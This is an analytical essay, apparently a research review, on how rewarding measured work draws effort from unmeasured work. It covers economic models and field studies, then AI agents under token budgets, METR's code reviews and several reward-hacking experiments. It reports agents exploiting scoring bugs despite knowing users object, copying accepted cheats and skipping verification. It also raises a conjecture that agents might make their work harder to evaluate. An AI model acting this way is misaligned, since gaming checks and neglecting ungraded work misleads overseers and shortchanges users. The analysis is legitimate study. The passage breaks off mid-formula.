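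Whether private or public provision is better depends on the functions, as in the general model. Hart and colleagues prove that costs are always lower under a private contractor, while quality can be higher or lower. Private provision is better if cost cutting does little harm to quality. Public provision is better if the harm is nearly as large as the savings, provided that public employees aren't much worse at improving quality or that there is little to improve. Under competition, a contractor that lowers quality loses revenue if customers can judge quality themselves and go elsewhere, so it has to take the harm into account.

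### Keeping the savings and using up a cap

In Hart and colleagues' model, quality falls because the contractor keeps the money saved by spending less on it. Unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher, the contractor doesn't have to trade one kind of effort for another. The cost of $e$ doesn't depend on $i$, so the contractor could do more of both.

Under many budgets, the worker can't keep what is left over. A cleaning firm paid a fixed monthly fee has a motive to underspend, because if it sends fewer cleaners, it keeps their wages. But a cleaner on a four-hour shift can't take unused hours home as money, and only chooses how to use them. The cleaner may use them all on the lobby, where the supervisor looks, and leave the back offices dirty. The shift itself gives the cleaner no reason to do this, though a reward for a clean lobby or a fear of complaints about it would. Without such a reason,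 the cleaner is like the builder on a fixed fee, who is willing to divide the time as the customer asks.

A firm that keeps the money it saves spends visibly less than the office is paying for. The cleaner who favours the lobby still works the full four hours, so only an inspection of the back offices would reveal the neglect. Taking back unspent money would remove the firm's motive but would not change which rooms the cleaner favours.

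Real workers often fall somewhere in between, because effort is a burden even when their hours are fixed, and a cleaner may take a long break. An AI agent under an ordinary token cap is closer to the cleaner than to the firm, though training that penalizes token use can give it a motive like the firm's.

### A bonus in five Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) is the clearest test of Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction on human workers. The researchers ran nine sessions in five factories in Fujian, China, with 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and accessories for GPS devices. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the products and didn't record who had made the faulty ones, so workers had little reason to fear being caught doing poor work. The researchers hired inspectors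 who secretly checked every unit and traced it to its maker.

Each session began with a baseline period. Half of the workers then got a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which the researchers set at about one standard deviation above average baseline output. The others got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. In the next round the groups swapped. In one session, the bonus averaged 25 yuan on top of daily pay of 60 to 65 yuan. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

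Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised hourly output by about 16% and the defect rate by about 72%. The defect figure is less reliable because about a quarter of the hourly defect rates were zero, and the researchers added a tiny number to every rate so that they could take logarithms. This gives a lot of weight to hours that went from no defects to one. They report that the size of the added number doesn't affect their conclusions. Plain averages show a smaller change. Workers made 0.9% of all possible errors at baseline, 1.2% after the encouraging letter and 1.6% with the bonus, and the difference between the letter and the bonus falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

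The effect also depended on how the factory normally paid its workers. Among workers on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% and the defect rate by 97%. Among workers who already earned a piece rate, output rose by only 3.7%, and the change in defects wasn't statistically significant. The journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), keeps this as its main result. In the researchers' model, piece-rate workers had already shifted their effort towards quantity before the experiment, so a further reward had little effect. Their result therefore doesn't show that they protect quality. The two groups also worked in different factories on different tasks, so the pay system may not be the only cause of the difference.

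After the encouraging letter alone, output rose by about 9% over the baseline, and the main regression showed no increase in defects. Workers could therefore produce more without lowering quality, at least up to a point, so the need for speed can't fully explain the extra defects under the bonus. The bonus still increased the number of good units, because defects were rare to begin with. An employer who could repair or replace the faulty units cheaply might reasonably keep the bonus.

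Hong and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier studies found little or no such trade-off. Experiments in Kenya and India, for instance, rewarded teachers for some aspects of their students' performance, which is close to the case Holmstrom and Milgrom began with. Those aspects improved without harm to the unrewarded ones. Hong and colleagues' explanation is that in many of these studies the employer could see the unrewarded quality, and workers who expect to keep their jobs have reason to care about what the employer sees. An earlier experiment in one of the same five factories supports this. It offered a bonus for quantity on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no loss of quality. A principal may therefore not need to pay for every aspect of the work, as long as workers think someone might look at the unrewarded ones.

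### Grade points for secure code

If effort follows rewards, rewarding a neglected kind of quality should improve it. Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Security Incentivization* with 84 software engineering students in Austria. The students worked in 14 teams, each of which built a multiplayer Android game over three sprints of several weeks. Eight teams could earn bonus points for better results from security scanners, and the other six for better results from a general code-quality scanner. Both groups could earn up to 20 grade points on top of the normal maximum of 200, enough to raise a student's final mark by a full grade. All teams saw both kinds of scan report.

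The teams with the security bonus had fewer security issues per line of code, with a median of 0.05 compared with 0.08 in the other group (p = 0.03). But the part of the game that runs on the phone had many more issues than the part that runs on the server. Once the researchers controlled for the part of the game and the sprint, the difference between the groups was no longer significant (p = 0.28).

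Other details make it hard to credit the bonus. At the end of the first sprint, before any bonus was available, the security-bonus teams' server code already had about a third as many issues as the other teams' code. These teams knew that a bonus was coming, but it was for improvement between sprints, so cleaning up early would have earned them nothing. They don't seem to have improved more afterwards either. Rass and colleagues divided each team's issue density by its density in the previous sprint, so a lower ratio is better. For server code, the average ratio was 4.9 with the security bonus and 2.7 without it, which isn't a significant difference. They interpret the higher ratio as a sign of greater effort, but by their formula it means that the code got worse.

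The study also can't show whether the security bonus drew effort away from anything else. The teams with the bonus wrote at least as much code as the others, but the results don't include a comparison of general code quality, where one would look for a decline.

### A fixed price for each hospital patient

American hospitals after 1983 were in much the same position as Hart and colleagues' contractor. Until then, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, had paid hospitals according to the care they provided. It switched to paying a fixed amount per patient, based on the diagnosis. Each extra day a patient stayed now cost the hospital money without bringing in more, so hospitals could gain by sending patients home early.

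Kahn, Keeler and colleagues (1990), in *Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation*, studied 14,012 Medicare patients who had one of five serious conditions and were treated in either 1981–82 or 1985–86. Hospital stays became 24% shorter between the two periods. Deaths in hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%, but shorter stays would explain some of that drop because more patients would die elsewhere. Deaths within a fixed period are a better guide. After adjustment for how sick patients were on arrival, deaths within 30 days were 1.1% lower, and deaths within 180 days barely changed, from 29.6% to 29.0%. By these measures, hospitals shortened stays without the harm that critics had expected.

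The researchers did find harm in something less obvious than death rates, the condition of patients when they left hospital. *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation* (Rogers, Draper and colleagues, 1990) concluded that the new system had made hospitals more likely to send patients home in an unstable condition. *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006), a summary of the whole project, reports that unstable discharges rose by 3 percentage points, or 22%. Within 90 days, 16% of patients discharged in an unstable condition had died, compared with 10% of those discharged in a stable one. Even if instability caused that entire gap, 3 more unstable patients in every 100 would mean roughly 2 more deaths per 1,000, too few to stand out in overall mortality.

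The whole country switched to the fixed price at the same time, so the researchers had no hospitals under the old system for comparison. Hospital care had been improving before 1983 and continued to improve afterward. The steady death rates could therefore mean that the fixed price did no harm, or that care would have improved more without it.

*The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payments* partly avoids this problem by comparing hospitals, since the reform cut the average price for some more than for others. Where prices fell, a larger share of deaths happened in hospital or soon after discharge, but the difference had disappeared one or two years later. Lower prices seem to have brought some deaths forward without changing how many patients had died by then. Readmissions also rose, which the study attributes to hospitals no longer earning more for additional treatment.

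Results from other countries don't settle the question. *The impact of diagnosis-related group payment on the hospitalization expenditure* found that after Chinese public hospitals moved to a fixed price per case, unplanned readmissions rose from 3.8% to 4.2% and patient complaints from 3.7% to 5.1%, with no significant change in mortality. But the paper's figures also show the share of acute and critical patients rising from 8% to 17% (the text calls this a decrease), and sicker patients could account for some of the readmissions. In Hong Kong, public hospitals adopted funding per case and later dropped it. *Evaluation of Length of Stay, Care Volume, In-Hospital Mortality* found that stays became shorter when the scheme began and longer when it ended. Deaths and emergency readmissions fell after it began but didn't change significantly when it ended, so the earlier improvement may have come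 from other reforms under way at the time.

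## Whether a tighter budget changes the mix of effort

The economic models explain how rewarding one kind of work can draw effort away from another. They mostly vary how the worker is paid, but the worry about AI agents is also about what happens when the worker's budget shrinks. Researchers have adapted these models to AI, and one adaptation proves, under its assumptions, that an agent on any fixed budget puts too little into ungraded work. The proof doesn't show that a smaller budget makes this worse, and in some simple examples it doesn't.

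### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat a reward function as a contract with gaps. Designers leave things out of rewards for much the same reasons that people leave things out of contracts. For example, a contract may omit quality because nobody could prove it in court, and a reward may omit it because nobody yet knows how to teach a system to recognise it. On this view, it is normal, rather than a blunder, for a reward to differ from what the designer wants.

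Unlike a human worker, who has interests of their own, an AI agent in principle has only the goal its designer gives it, but the agent and designer can still come into conflict if the written goal differs from the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a designer who thinks of fetching coffee as one task when it is really two, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. With self-driving cars, it's fairly easy to reward a quick arrival without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward making room for other drivers. They suggest that designers may need to weaken the reward for speed so that a much less reliable reward for cooperation can have some effect.

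Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's best-known example involves a robot that earns its reward only by moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, because people read implied terms into their contracts and expect courts, employers or their own conscience to enforce them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then add a time limit. If the worker can't move all the boxes in time without breaking the vase, the implied terms no longer give an easy answer. Breaking it may be right if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, and wrong if the patients consider the vase sacred. A tight token budget can create the same problem for the online shop's agent. The agent plainly ought to update the documentation when it has plenty of tokens, but when it has few, it must judge what the shop would give up.

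### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) adds an explicit limit on resources. In its model, the state of the world $s$ has $L$ attributes that a human cares about, and the human's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and $C$ also rises with each attribute, so improving one eventually means giving up some of another. A robot gets an objective that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and it changes the world step by step to score better on that objective.

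Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the process wouldn't have settled down.

A further theorem shows that optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the human's welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough. A typical case is one in which the human gains less and less from each further improvement in an attribute. The result applies poorly to a single bug fix, because documentation can't get worse than missing or misleading.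 NeurIPS's summary of its reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), also includes a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1.

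In the same example, if the resource limit falls from 100 to 25, the best state has 2.5 of each attribute, and the system ends with about 3.5 each of revenue and engagement. Utility is still 29% below the best possible. Diversity and well-being are still at zero, and the tighter limit can't increase their neglect because they were already at zero when resources were ample.

The model does predict that neglect grows with the amount of optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system starts with high diversity and well-being. As it optimises its objective, utility first rises, then levels off and falls. If a token cap stops an agent early, a tighter cap could therefore protect qualities that the agent would otherwise reduce. Suppose the shop asks for a faster checkout page and grades only its speed. The agent might fix one slow database query on a small budget, but with a large one it might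 also remove helpful error messages to save a few more milliseconds.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two main remedies. The first is to require the robot to leave the attributes missing from its objective as they are. Any gain on a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain. This would stop the shop's agent from deleting error messages, but it wouldn't get a new page of documentation written, because the page doesn't exist at the start. The second is for the human to revise the objective at regular intervals so that it always names whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it takes. Utility then improves as long as the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the objective is revised. Under some further assumptions, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

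### Dividing a fixed budget

Wang and Huang come closest to the situation of an agent with a token cap. They begin with five axioms:

1. The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent's resources are finite.
5. The number of dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools that the agent can combine.

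Their main result uses the first four of these, along with an assumption about how the agent decides. It acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, $\sum_i \tilde w_i\, g_i(e_i)$, with total effort of at most $B$. As before, $e_i$ is the effort on part $i$ and $g_i(e_i)$ is the quality it buys, which rises more slowly as effort increases. The weights mix the grader's rewards with the principal's values:

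$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if part } i \text{ is measured}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it is unmeasured,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for a measured part, and $w_i$ and $\lambda$ again stand for the principal's values and the pull of evaluation.

Under Proposition 1, an unmeasured part of the work never gets more effort than the principal would choose, and it gets less whenever both the agent and the principal would put some effort into every part. The agent's division of effort also differs from the principal's ideal, which leaves the principal worse off.

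The proof compares the agent's weights with the principal's. The ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$ is $1-\lambda$ for unmeasured work and always higher for measured work. Both the agent and the ideal planner divide effort so that the last token spent on each part adds the same weighted value, with the agent using its own weights and the planner using the principal's. If the agent gave an unmeasured part more than the ideal, its last token there would bring a lower return than in the ideal plan. No other part has a lower weight ratio, so to equalize returns the agent would have to give every other part more than the ideal too. That is impossible because the agent and the planner have the same budget.

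Even a weak reward can attract too much effort. Wang and Huang claim that, if all parts have the same returns, a measured part gets less effort than the ideal whenever the grader values it less than the principal does. That isn't true in general. Suppose the principal values two parts equally at 1, and the grader rewards only one of them, at 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the agent's weights are 0.6 and 0.2. If the returns to effort are $\ln(1+e)$ and the budget is 10 units, the agent puts 8 into the measured part, while the principal would put in 5. When returns are the same, whether a part gets too much effort depends on how the ratio of the agent's weight to the principal's compares with the same ratio for the other parts.

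Wang and Huang hold the budget $B$ constant throughout the proposition and leave experiments that vary it to future work. Elsewhere they use $B$ to represent how capable the agent is, and they worry about it growing. They conjecture that above some threshold, an agent would start spending resources on making its work harder to evaluate.

Newer contract models of AI agents don't answer the question either. Each treats effort as a single quantity, so it can predict that an agent will do less but not which parts of the work it will cut. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the agent chooses a language model and a number of tokens, and the principal sees only the output's quality and pays a share of it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models personal assistants that work for the same principal for a long time, with a hidden effort level between 0 and 1 that raises the chance of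 success.

### How a cut falls on the two kinds of work

Suppose the principal values two kinds of work equally, at 1 each, and the grader rewards only one of them, also at 1. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the agent's weights are 1 for measured work and 0.2 for unmeasured work. Let $m$ and $u$ be the effort on each, with $m + u = B$. How a smaller budget changes the mix of effort depends on how quality rises with effort.

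**Returns of $\ln(1+e)$.** The agent equates the weighted returns to the last unit of effort,

$$\frac{1}{1+m} = \frac{0.2}{1+u}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad u = \frac{B-4}{6}.$$

With a budget of 22 units, the agent spends 3 on unmeasured work. It spends 1 when the budget is 10, and nothing when the budget is 4 or less. The unmeasured share falls from 14% to 10% to zero, while the principal would choose half at every budget. This is the pattern people worry about, and it arises because even the first unit of unmeasured effort has only a limited return, so the agent drops that work altogether when tokens are scarce enough.

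When returns are $\sqrt{e}$, the corresponding condition is $\sqrt{u} = 0.2\sqrt{m}$, so $u = 0.04m$ and unmeasured work gets $1/26$ of the budget. This share is smaller than in the first example with either 22 units or 10, but a tighter budget doesn't change it. The agent always does a little unmeasured work because the first bit is so productive.

Suppose the measured work has a **pass mark** of 8 units, and anything beyond that adds nothing. With a budget of 22 units, the agent spends 8 on passing and 14 on unmeasured work. If the budget falls to 10, it still spends 8 on passing and has 2 left, so the whole cut of 12 units falls on unmeasured work. The shop's test suite is similar because it returns only a pass or a fail. But the cut is triage if a working repair matters more to the shop than 8 more units of documentation.

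The first two cases follow from a general rule. As long as both kinds of work get some effort, a small change in the budget is divided according to

$$\frac{de_i}{dB} = \frac{T_i}{\sum_j T_j}, \qquad T_i = -\frac{g_i'(e_i)}{g_i''(e_i)},$$

where $T_i$ is large if the returns to part $i$ fade slowly. For $\ln(1+e)$, $T$ is $1+e$, so with 22 units the two values are 20 and 4, and unmeasured work bears a sixth of a small cut. That is more than its current share of about a seventh. For $\sqrt{e}$, $T$ is $2e$, so each part bears a cut in exact proportion to what it has. The agent's weights influence the result only through the starting levels of effort. Knowing that an agent cares little about ungraded work therefore isn't enough to predict what a cut will do.

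A budget cut can raise the share of unmeasured work. Suppose the only unmeasured job is a short report that takes 1 unit and is worth 1 to the principal and 0.2 to the agent, while $m$ units of measured work return $\sqrt{m}$. With 22 units, writing the report reduces the return from measured work by about 0.11, so the agent writes it. With 10 units, the loss is 0.16 and the agent still writes the report, which now takes up 10% of the budget instead of 5%. With 4 units, the loss is 0.27, so the agent drops the report, although the principal would still want it.

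The table gives the units spent on unmeasured work in each case.

| Returns to effort | Agent, budget 22 | Agent, budget 10 | Agent, budget 4 | Principal's choice at 22, 10 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln(1+e)$ for both | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11, 5, 2 |
| $\sqrt{e}$ for both | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 11, 5, 2 |
| Pass mark at 8 units | 14 | 2 | 4 | 14, 2, 4 |
| One-unit report | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The pass-mark row shows a 4 because an agent that correctly predicts it can't pass gains nothing from working on the measured part, so it spends its whole budget on the unmeasured part. Real agents predict their token use poorly, so I expect most of them would instead spend all 4 units on a repair they never finish.

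In the logarithmic case, cutting the budget from 22 to 10 lowers measured quality from 3.00 to 2.30 and unmeasured quality from 1.39 to 0.69. Both fall by 0.69 points, which is a 23% drop in measured quality and a 50% drop in unmeasured quality. If the agent also expected a grade for the unmeasured work, the quality of that work would rise by 1.10 points on either budget. The quantity $S$, which compares the effect of expected grading under tight and loose budgets, would therefore be zero, even though the share of unmeasured work had fallen. Researchers who measure only a difference in points could miss this shift, so they should also report proportions and, where they can, the tokens spent on each part.

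The effect of a tighter budget is much clearer for the one-unit report. On a budget of 22, the agent writes the report whether or not anyone will grade it, but on a budget of 4, it writes it only if it expects a grade. So the claim that tight budgets cause neglect is easiest to test on small jobs that have a definite end and that agents normally do when they have tokens to spare, such as adding a line to a change log.

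### Where the assumptions may fail

In Wang and Huang's model, effort on one part does nothing for any other part. In practice, effort on one part often helps another, as when an agent's own tests help it get the repair right. Suppose that in the logarithmic case, each unit spent on tests does half as much for the repair as a unit spent on the repair directly. With budgets of 22, 10 and 4 units, the agent then spends 6.8, 2.8 and 0.8 units on tests, instead of 3, 1 and 0. The shop would want more tests too, so the agent may still do too few. Wang and Huang acknowledge that such links weaken their result, but they point out that neglect persists for any quality that isn't closely tied to something the grader measures. For this reason, I expect documentation to suffer more than tests.

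Another objection is that a human reviewer, or a model acting as judge, can take in the whole piece of work at once. Wang and Huang reply that a judge who gives a single score provides only one dimension of feedback, however much went into it. I don't find this convincing. In their own model, the agent maximises a single weighted sum, so its effort depends on which qualities affect that sum. If one overall score weighted every quality as the principal does, $r_i$ would equal $w_i$ for every part, the agent's weights would match the principal's, and the neglect would disappear. But judges overlook some qualities and overrate others. For example, a reviewer can see at a glance that the documentation exists, but might not notice a security hole.

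The result also depends heavily on $\lambda$. The examples used 0.8, which makes the agent care far more about the grade than about the shop. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the agent in the logarithmic case would spend 9.7, 4.3 and 1.7 units on unmeasured work, close to the ideal of 11, 5 and 2. Wang and Huang argue that agents undeniably respond to evaluation, because otherwise training them would be pointless. Responding to evaluation in training is compatible with a $\lambda$ near zero on the job, because training can give an agent habits that it keeps when no one is grading. If developers reward good documentation during training, the agent may go on writing it for a shop that never checks. Experiments would have to measure $\lambda$ on the job.

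There is a little evidence that announced rewards don't always matter. In 240 runs with two models, Su found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the agents succeeded (p = 0.62). Changing the resources the agents actually received raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. But Su measured whether the task succeeded, so the study could have missed a shift from unmeasured to measured work.

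Wang and Huang also conclude that broader evaluation and better values are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. Their inequality implies the opposite. If $\lambda$ is zero, the agent already does what the principal wants, so a broader check has no neglect to correct. Broader checks help most with agents that care a lot about grades.

The model further assumes that the agent knows what the grader measures. An agent that is unsure could spread its effort more widely. Similarly, *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, shows that AI developers have reason to work on more tasks when they can't tell which ones a benchmark will include. The model also assumes that the agent plans its whole budget in advance. If it does the repair first and writes the documentation with whatever is left, a budget cut will reduce the work on documentation rather than the repair,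 as in the pass-mark case, even if the agent values both equally.

An agent with the right values may make the same cuts as one that cares only about its grade. The pass mark is one example, and very small budgets are another. Suppose returns are $\ln(1+e)$ and the principal values the unmeasured work half as much as the measured work. With a budget of 1 unit, the principal would spend all of it on the measured work, and so would an agent with $\lambda = 0.8$, so the principal loses nothing. The second and third parts of Proposition 1 fail here because they hold only if the principal or the agent would put some effort into both kinds of work. The grader's influence can therefore be hardest to detect when budgets are tightest.

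### Whether more tools mean less coverage

Wang and Huang's fifth axiom leads to a separate prediction, that evaluation will cover a shrinking share of what matters as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passes the output of one to the other properly. With $T$ tools, the number of qualities is at least

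$$N(T) \ge T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of pairs that interact in a way that matters. If each measured quality costs at least some fixed amount to evaluate, and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than $T^2$, the share of qualities that the evaluation covers tends to zero.

For instance, suppose every pair of tools interacts and the developer adds two checks for each tool. With 5 tools, there are 15 qualities and 10 checks, so coverage is 67%. With 20 tools, there are 210 qualities and 40 checks, so coverage is 19%. With 50 tools, coverage is 8%.

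The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every interaction needs its own check. A single test that buys something from the shop exercises the web page, the payment service and the database together. Software testers use this to cover many combinations at once, and the number of tests needed to cover every pair of settings grows only logarithmically with the number of settings. *Our Research Program*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, reports that all or nearly all of the software failures in thousands of reports involved at most six interacting variables. Covering interactions may therefore take far fewer checks than Wang and Huang suppose. But these tests catch only problems that show up as failures, so they would miss out-of-date documentation.

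Low coverage also doesn't have to mean severe neglect. When qualities are simply counted, a rare interaction between two minor tools counts as much as the security of customers' card details. Wang and Huang cite Proposition 1 to infer that neglect grows as coverage falls, but that proposition compares the agent with the ideal for one fixed set of qualities and doesn't establish how the gap changes when the set grows. If most of the new qualities matter very little to the principal, coverage could approach zero while the loss stayed small.

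Wang and Huang propose testing the prediction by giving the same model more tools and checking whether the qualities that nobody evaluates get worse. Such an experiment would have to account for the budget, because descriptions of extra tools take up tokens. Under a cap that counts the full text at every call, those descriptions count against the budget again in every round. A larger set of tools would then leave fewer tokens for the task itself, and documentation could suffer for that reason alone.

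## Whether agents put less into work that is not checked

Wang and Huang's proof assumes that an agent directs its effort toward what its grader measures. Real agents may do this strongly, weakly or not at all, whatever their budget. Most of the evidence comes from software projects in which people reviewed code that an automated check had already scored. The reviewers found a large gap between measured and unmeasured quality, but an agent can leave such a gap without withholding effort.

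### Code that passed its tests

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 is an early comparison. METR, which tests AI systems, gave 18 real issues from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average, and had written tests for their own solutions. The agent never saw these tests and passed them in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points).

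METR's staff then reviewed one run for each of 15 issues. Only four of these runs had passed the tests, and none of the 15 was good enough to *merge* (add to the project) without changes. The table shows the share of runs with each kind of defect.

| Defect | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
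| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with the code | 64% | 50% |

A single run accounts for 25 points in the last column, so the two columns are hard to compare. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each passing run, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole job. One of these runs added a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji in half. The function worked, but its code was wordy, duplicated something the project already had, and lacked adequate tests and documentation.

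METR's follow-up in March 2026 was much larger, and its reviewers were maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that agents had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

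METR used this figure to correct for noise in the maintainers' decisions. If they accept 34% of a model's patches, for instance, the corrected rate is 34/68, or 50%. The acceptance rate was about 35 percentage points below the automated score before the correction and about 24 points below it afterward (standard error 2.7 points).

Part of this gap comes from patches that maintainers rejected because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, rather than because of style or documentation. Better tests would have caught these failures. But METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because the agents hadn't been prompted to write proper ones, so the study doesn't measure whether agents neglect to write tests.

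METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after reading a reviewer's comments. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The models are also old, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. The gap seemed to be widening by 9.6 points a year, but that estimate falls to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when only the leading model at each date is included.

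Newer models still fall short of maintainers' standards on harder tasks. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, runs a benchmark in which maintainers write both the tasks and the grading criteria. A patch scores zero if it has a fault that would stop a maintainer from merging it, and otherwise earns credit for each criterion it meets. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores reflect both failed repairs and poor quality, so they can't be compared with METR's 24 points.

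### Skill, knowledge or effort

An agent may leave out documentation because it can't write it well, because it doesn't know any is expected, or because the documentation isn't graded. Only the last is withheld effort. To test for it, researchers could request documentation in every run but announce in only some that it will be graded. Better documentation in those runs would show that the agent had been holding back in the others. If the documentation is poor even when graded, researchers could make it the only task to see whether the agent is able to write it.

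METR's first study was a small, unintended test of this. The prompt told the agent to run any style checks the project had, but three of the four passing runs still had formatting, style or type errors. The prompt didn't mention documentation, so the agent would have had to infer from the rest of the code that the project expected it. But the prompt did mention a reviewer who knew little about the project, which gave the agent some reason to think that a reader would notice missing documentation. A belief that nobody would look is therefore not a good explanation for leaving it out. Training could still have given the agent a habit of stopping once the code worked.

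The first version of Cognition's benchmark made more of the requirements explicit. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts that include each project's rules for tests, style checks and code style. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. One task asked the model to write a function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in the program. When a warning ran over several lines, the model consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the others the old way. The output is the same for now, but the code could break if someone later changes where warnings go. Sending every line through the function would have taken hardly any more tokens, so this looks like poor judgement rather than saved effort.

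Other failures are harder to classify. Cognition's October version puts more weight on *thoroughness*, which covers things an agent should work out for itself. For example, the prompt may point to a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the first may not realise that it should look for others, or it may have stopped looking early. Searching the rest of the code uses tokens, so low effort is a plausible explanation, but Cognition emphasises that models follow long, careful specifications very well and struggle to infer what users want.

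Agents also do work that nobody needs. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) is a benchmark that measures unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, and the emoji function in METR's study contained redundant input checks. An agent that writes needless checks while skipping the documentation uses its effort badly but doesn't save much of it.

Experiments on cheating separate the causes better because they keep the task fixed and change what the agent is told or shown. Much of the cheating probably doesn't come from ignorance of what users want. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models that exploited bugs in scoring code were aware that users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. In one set of results in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when asked to use only methods the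 task's designer probably intended.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security puzzles under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Under it, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, although it rose in four models. The models had the same skills under every prompt, so skill can't explain the fall. But the strictest prompt both clarified the rules and added a penalty, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

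In experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) varied whether agents saw other agents' cheating accepted. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with nothing to copy, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat did
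 so again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

Some of Vaid's experiments changed only whether the teammate's cheat was labelled as accepted or rejected. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, which fits the idea that agents put their effort into what is checked. But most agents also copied it when it was labelled as rejected. An agent that was working out what would pass should have avoided a method it had just seen fail, so a lot of the behaviour seems to be imitation.

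Cheating is also an imperfect proxy for neglect, because cheating raises the agent's score and leaving out documentation doesn't. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes somewhat closer to measuring neglect, because it counts skipped verification steps as one kind of exploit. At least one of the 13 models tested had an exploit rate of 0%, meaning it did the tasks without taking the available shortcuts.

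Together, the experiments on cheating make it likely that many agents respond to what gets their work accepted. They are much weaker evidence that an agent will skip documentation because nobody grades it, if the agent knows the shop wants documentation and has tokens to spare.

### Whether effort costs a model anything

A language model doesn't get tired, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher does, or keep the money it doesn't spend, as Hart and colleagues' contractor does. If the agent loses nothing by writing documentation, even a slight concern for the shop's wishes should be enough to make it do so.

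This objection partly fails when the budget is tight, because tokens spent on documentation aren't available for the repair. When tokens are plentiful, the objection is a good one unless training penalizes their use, as it often does. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes length penalties as a primary way to make reasoning models more efficient, and Cursor's penalty for coding agents covers tool calls and final messages as well as reasoning.

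*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the simplest form of such a reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma\,|o| & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

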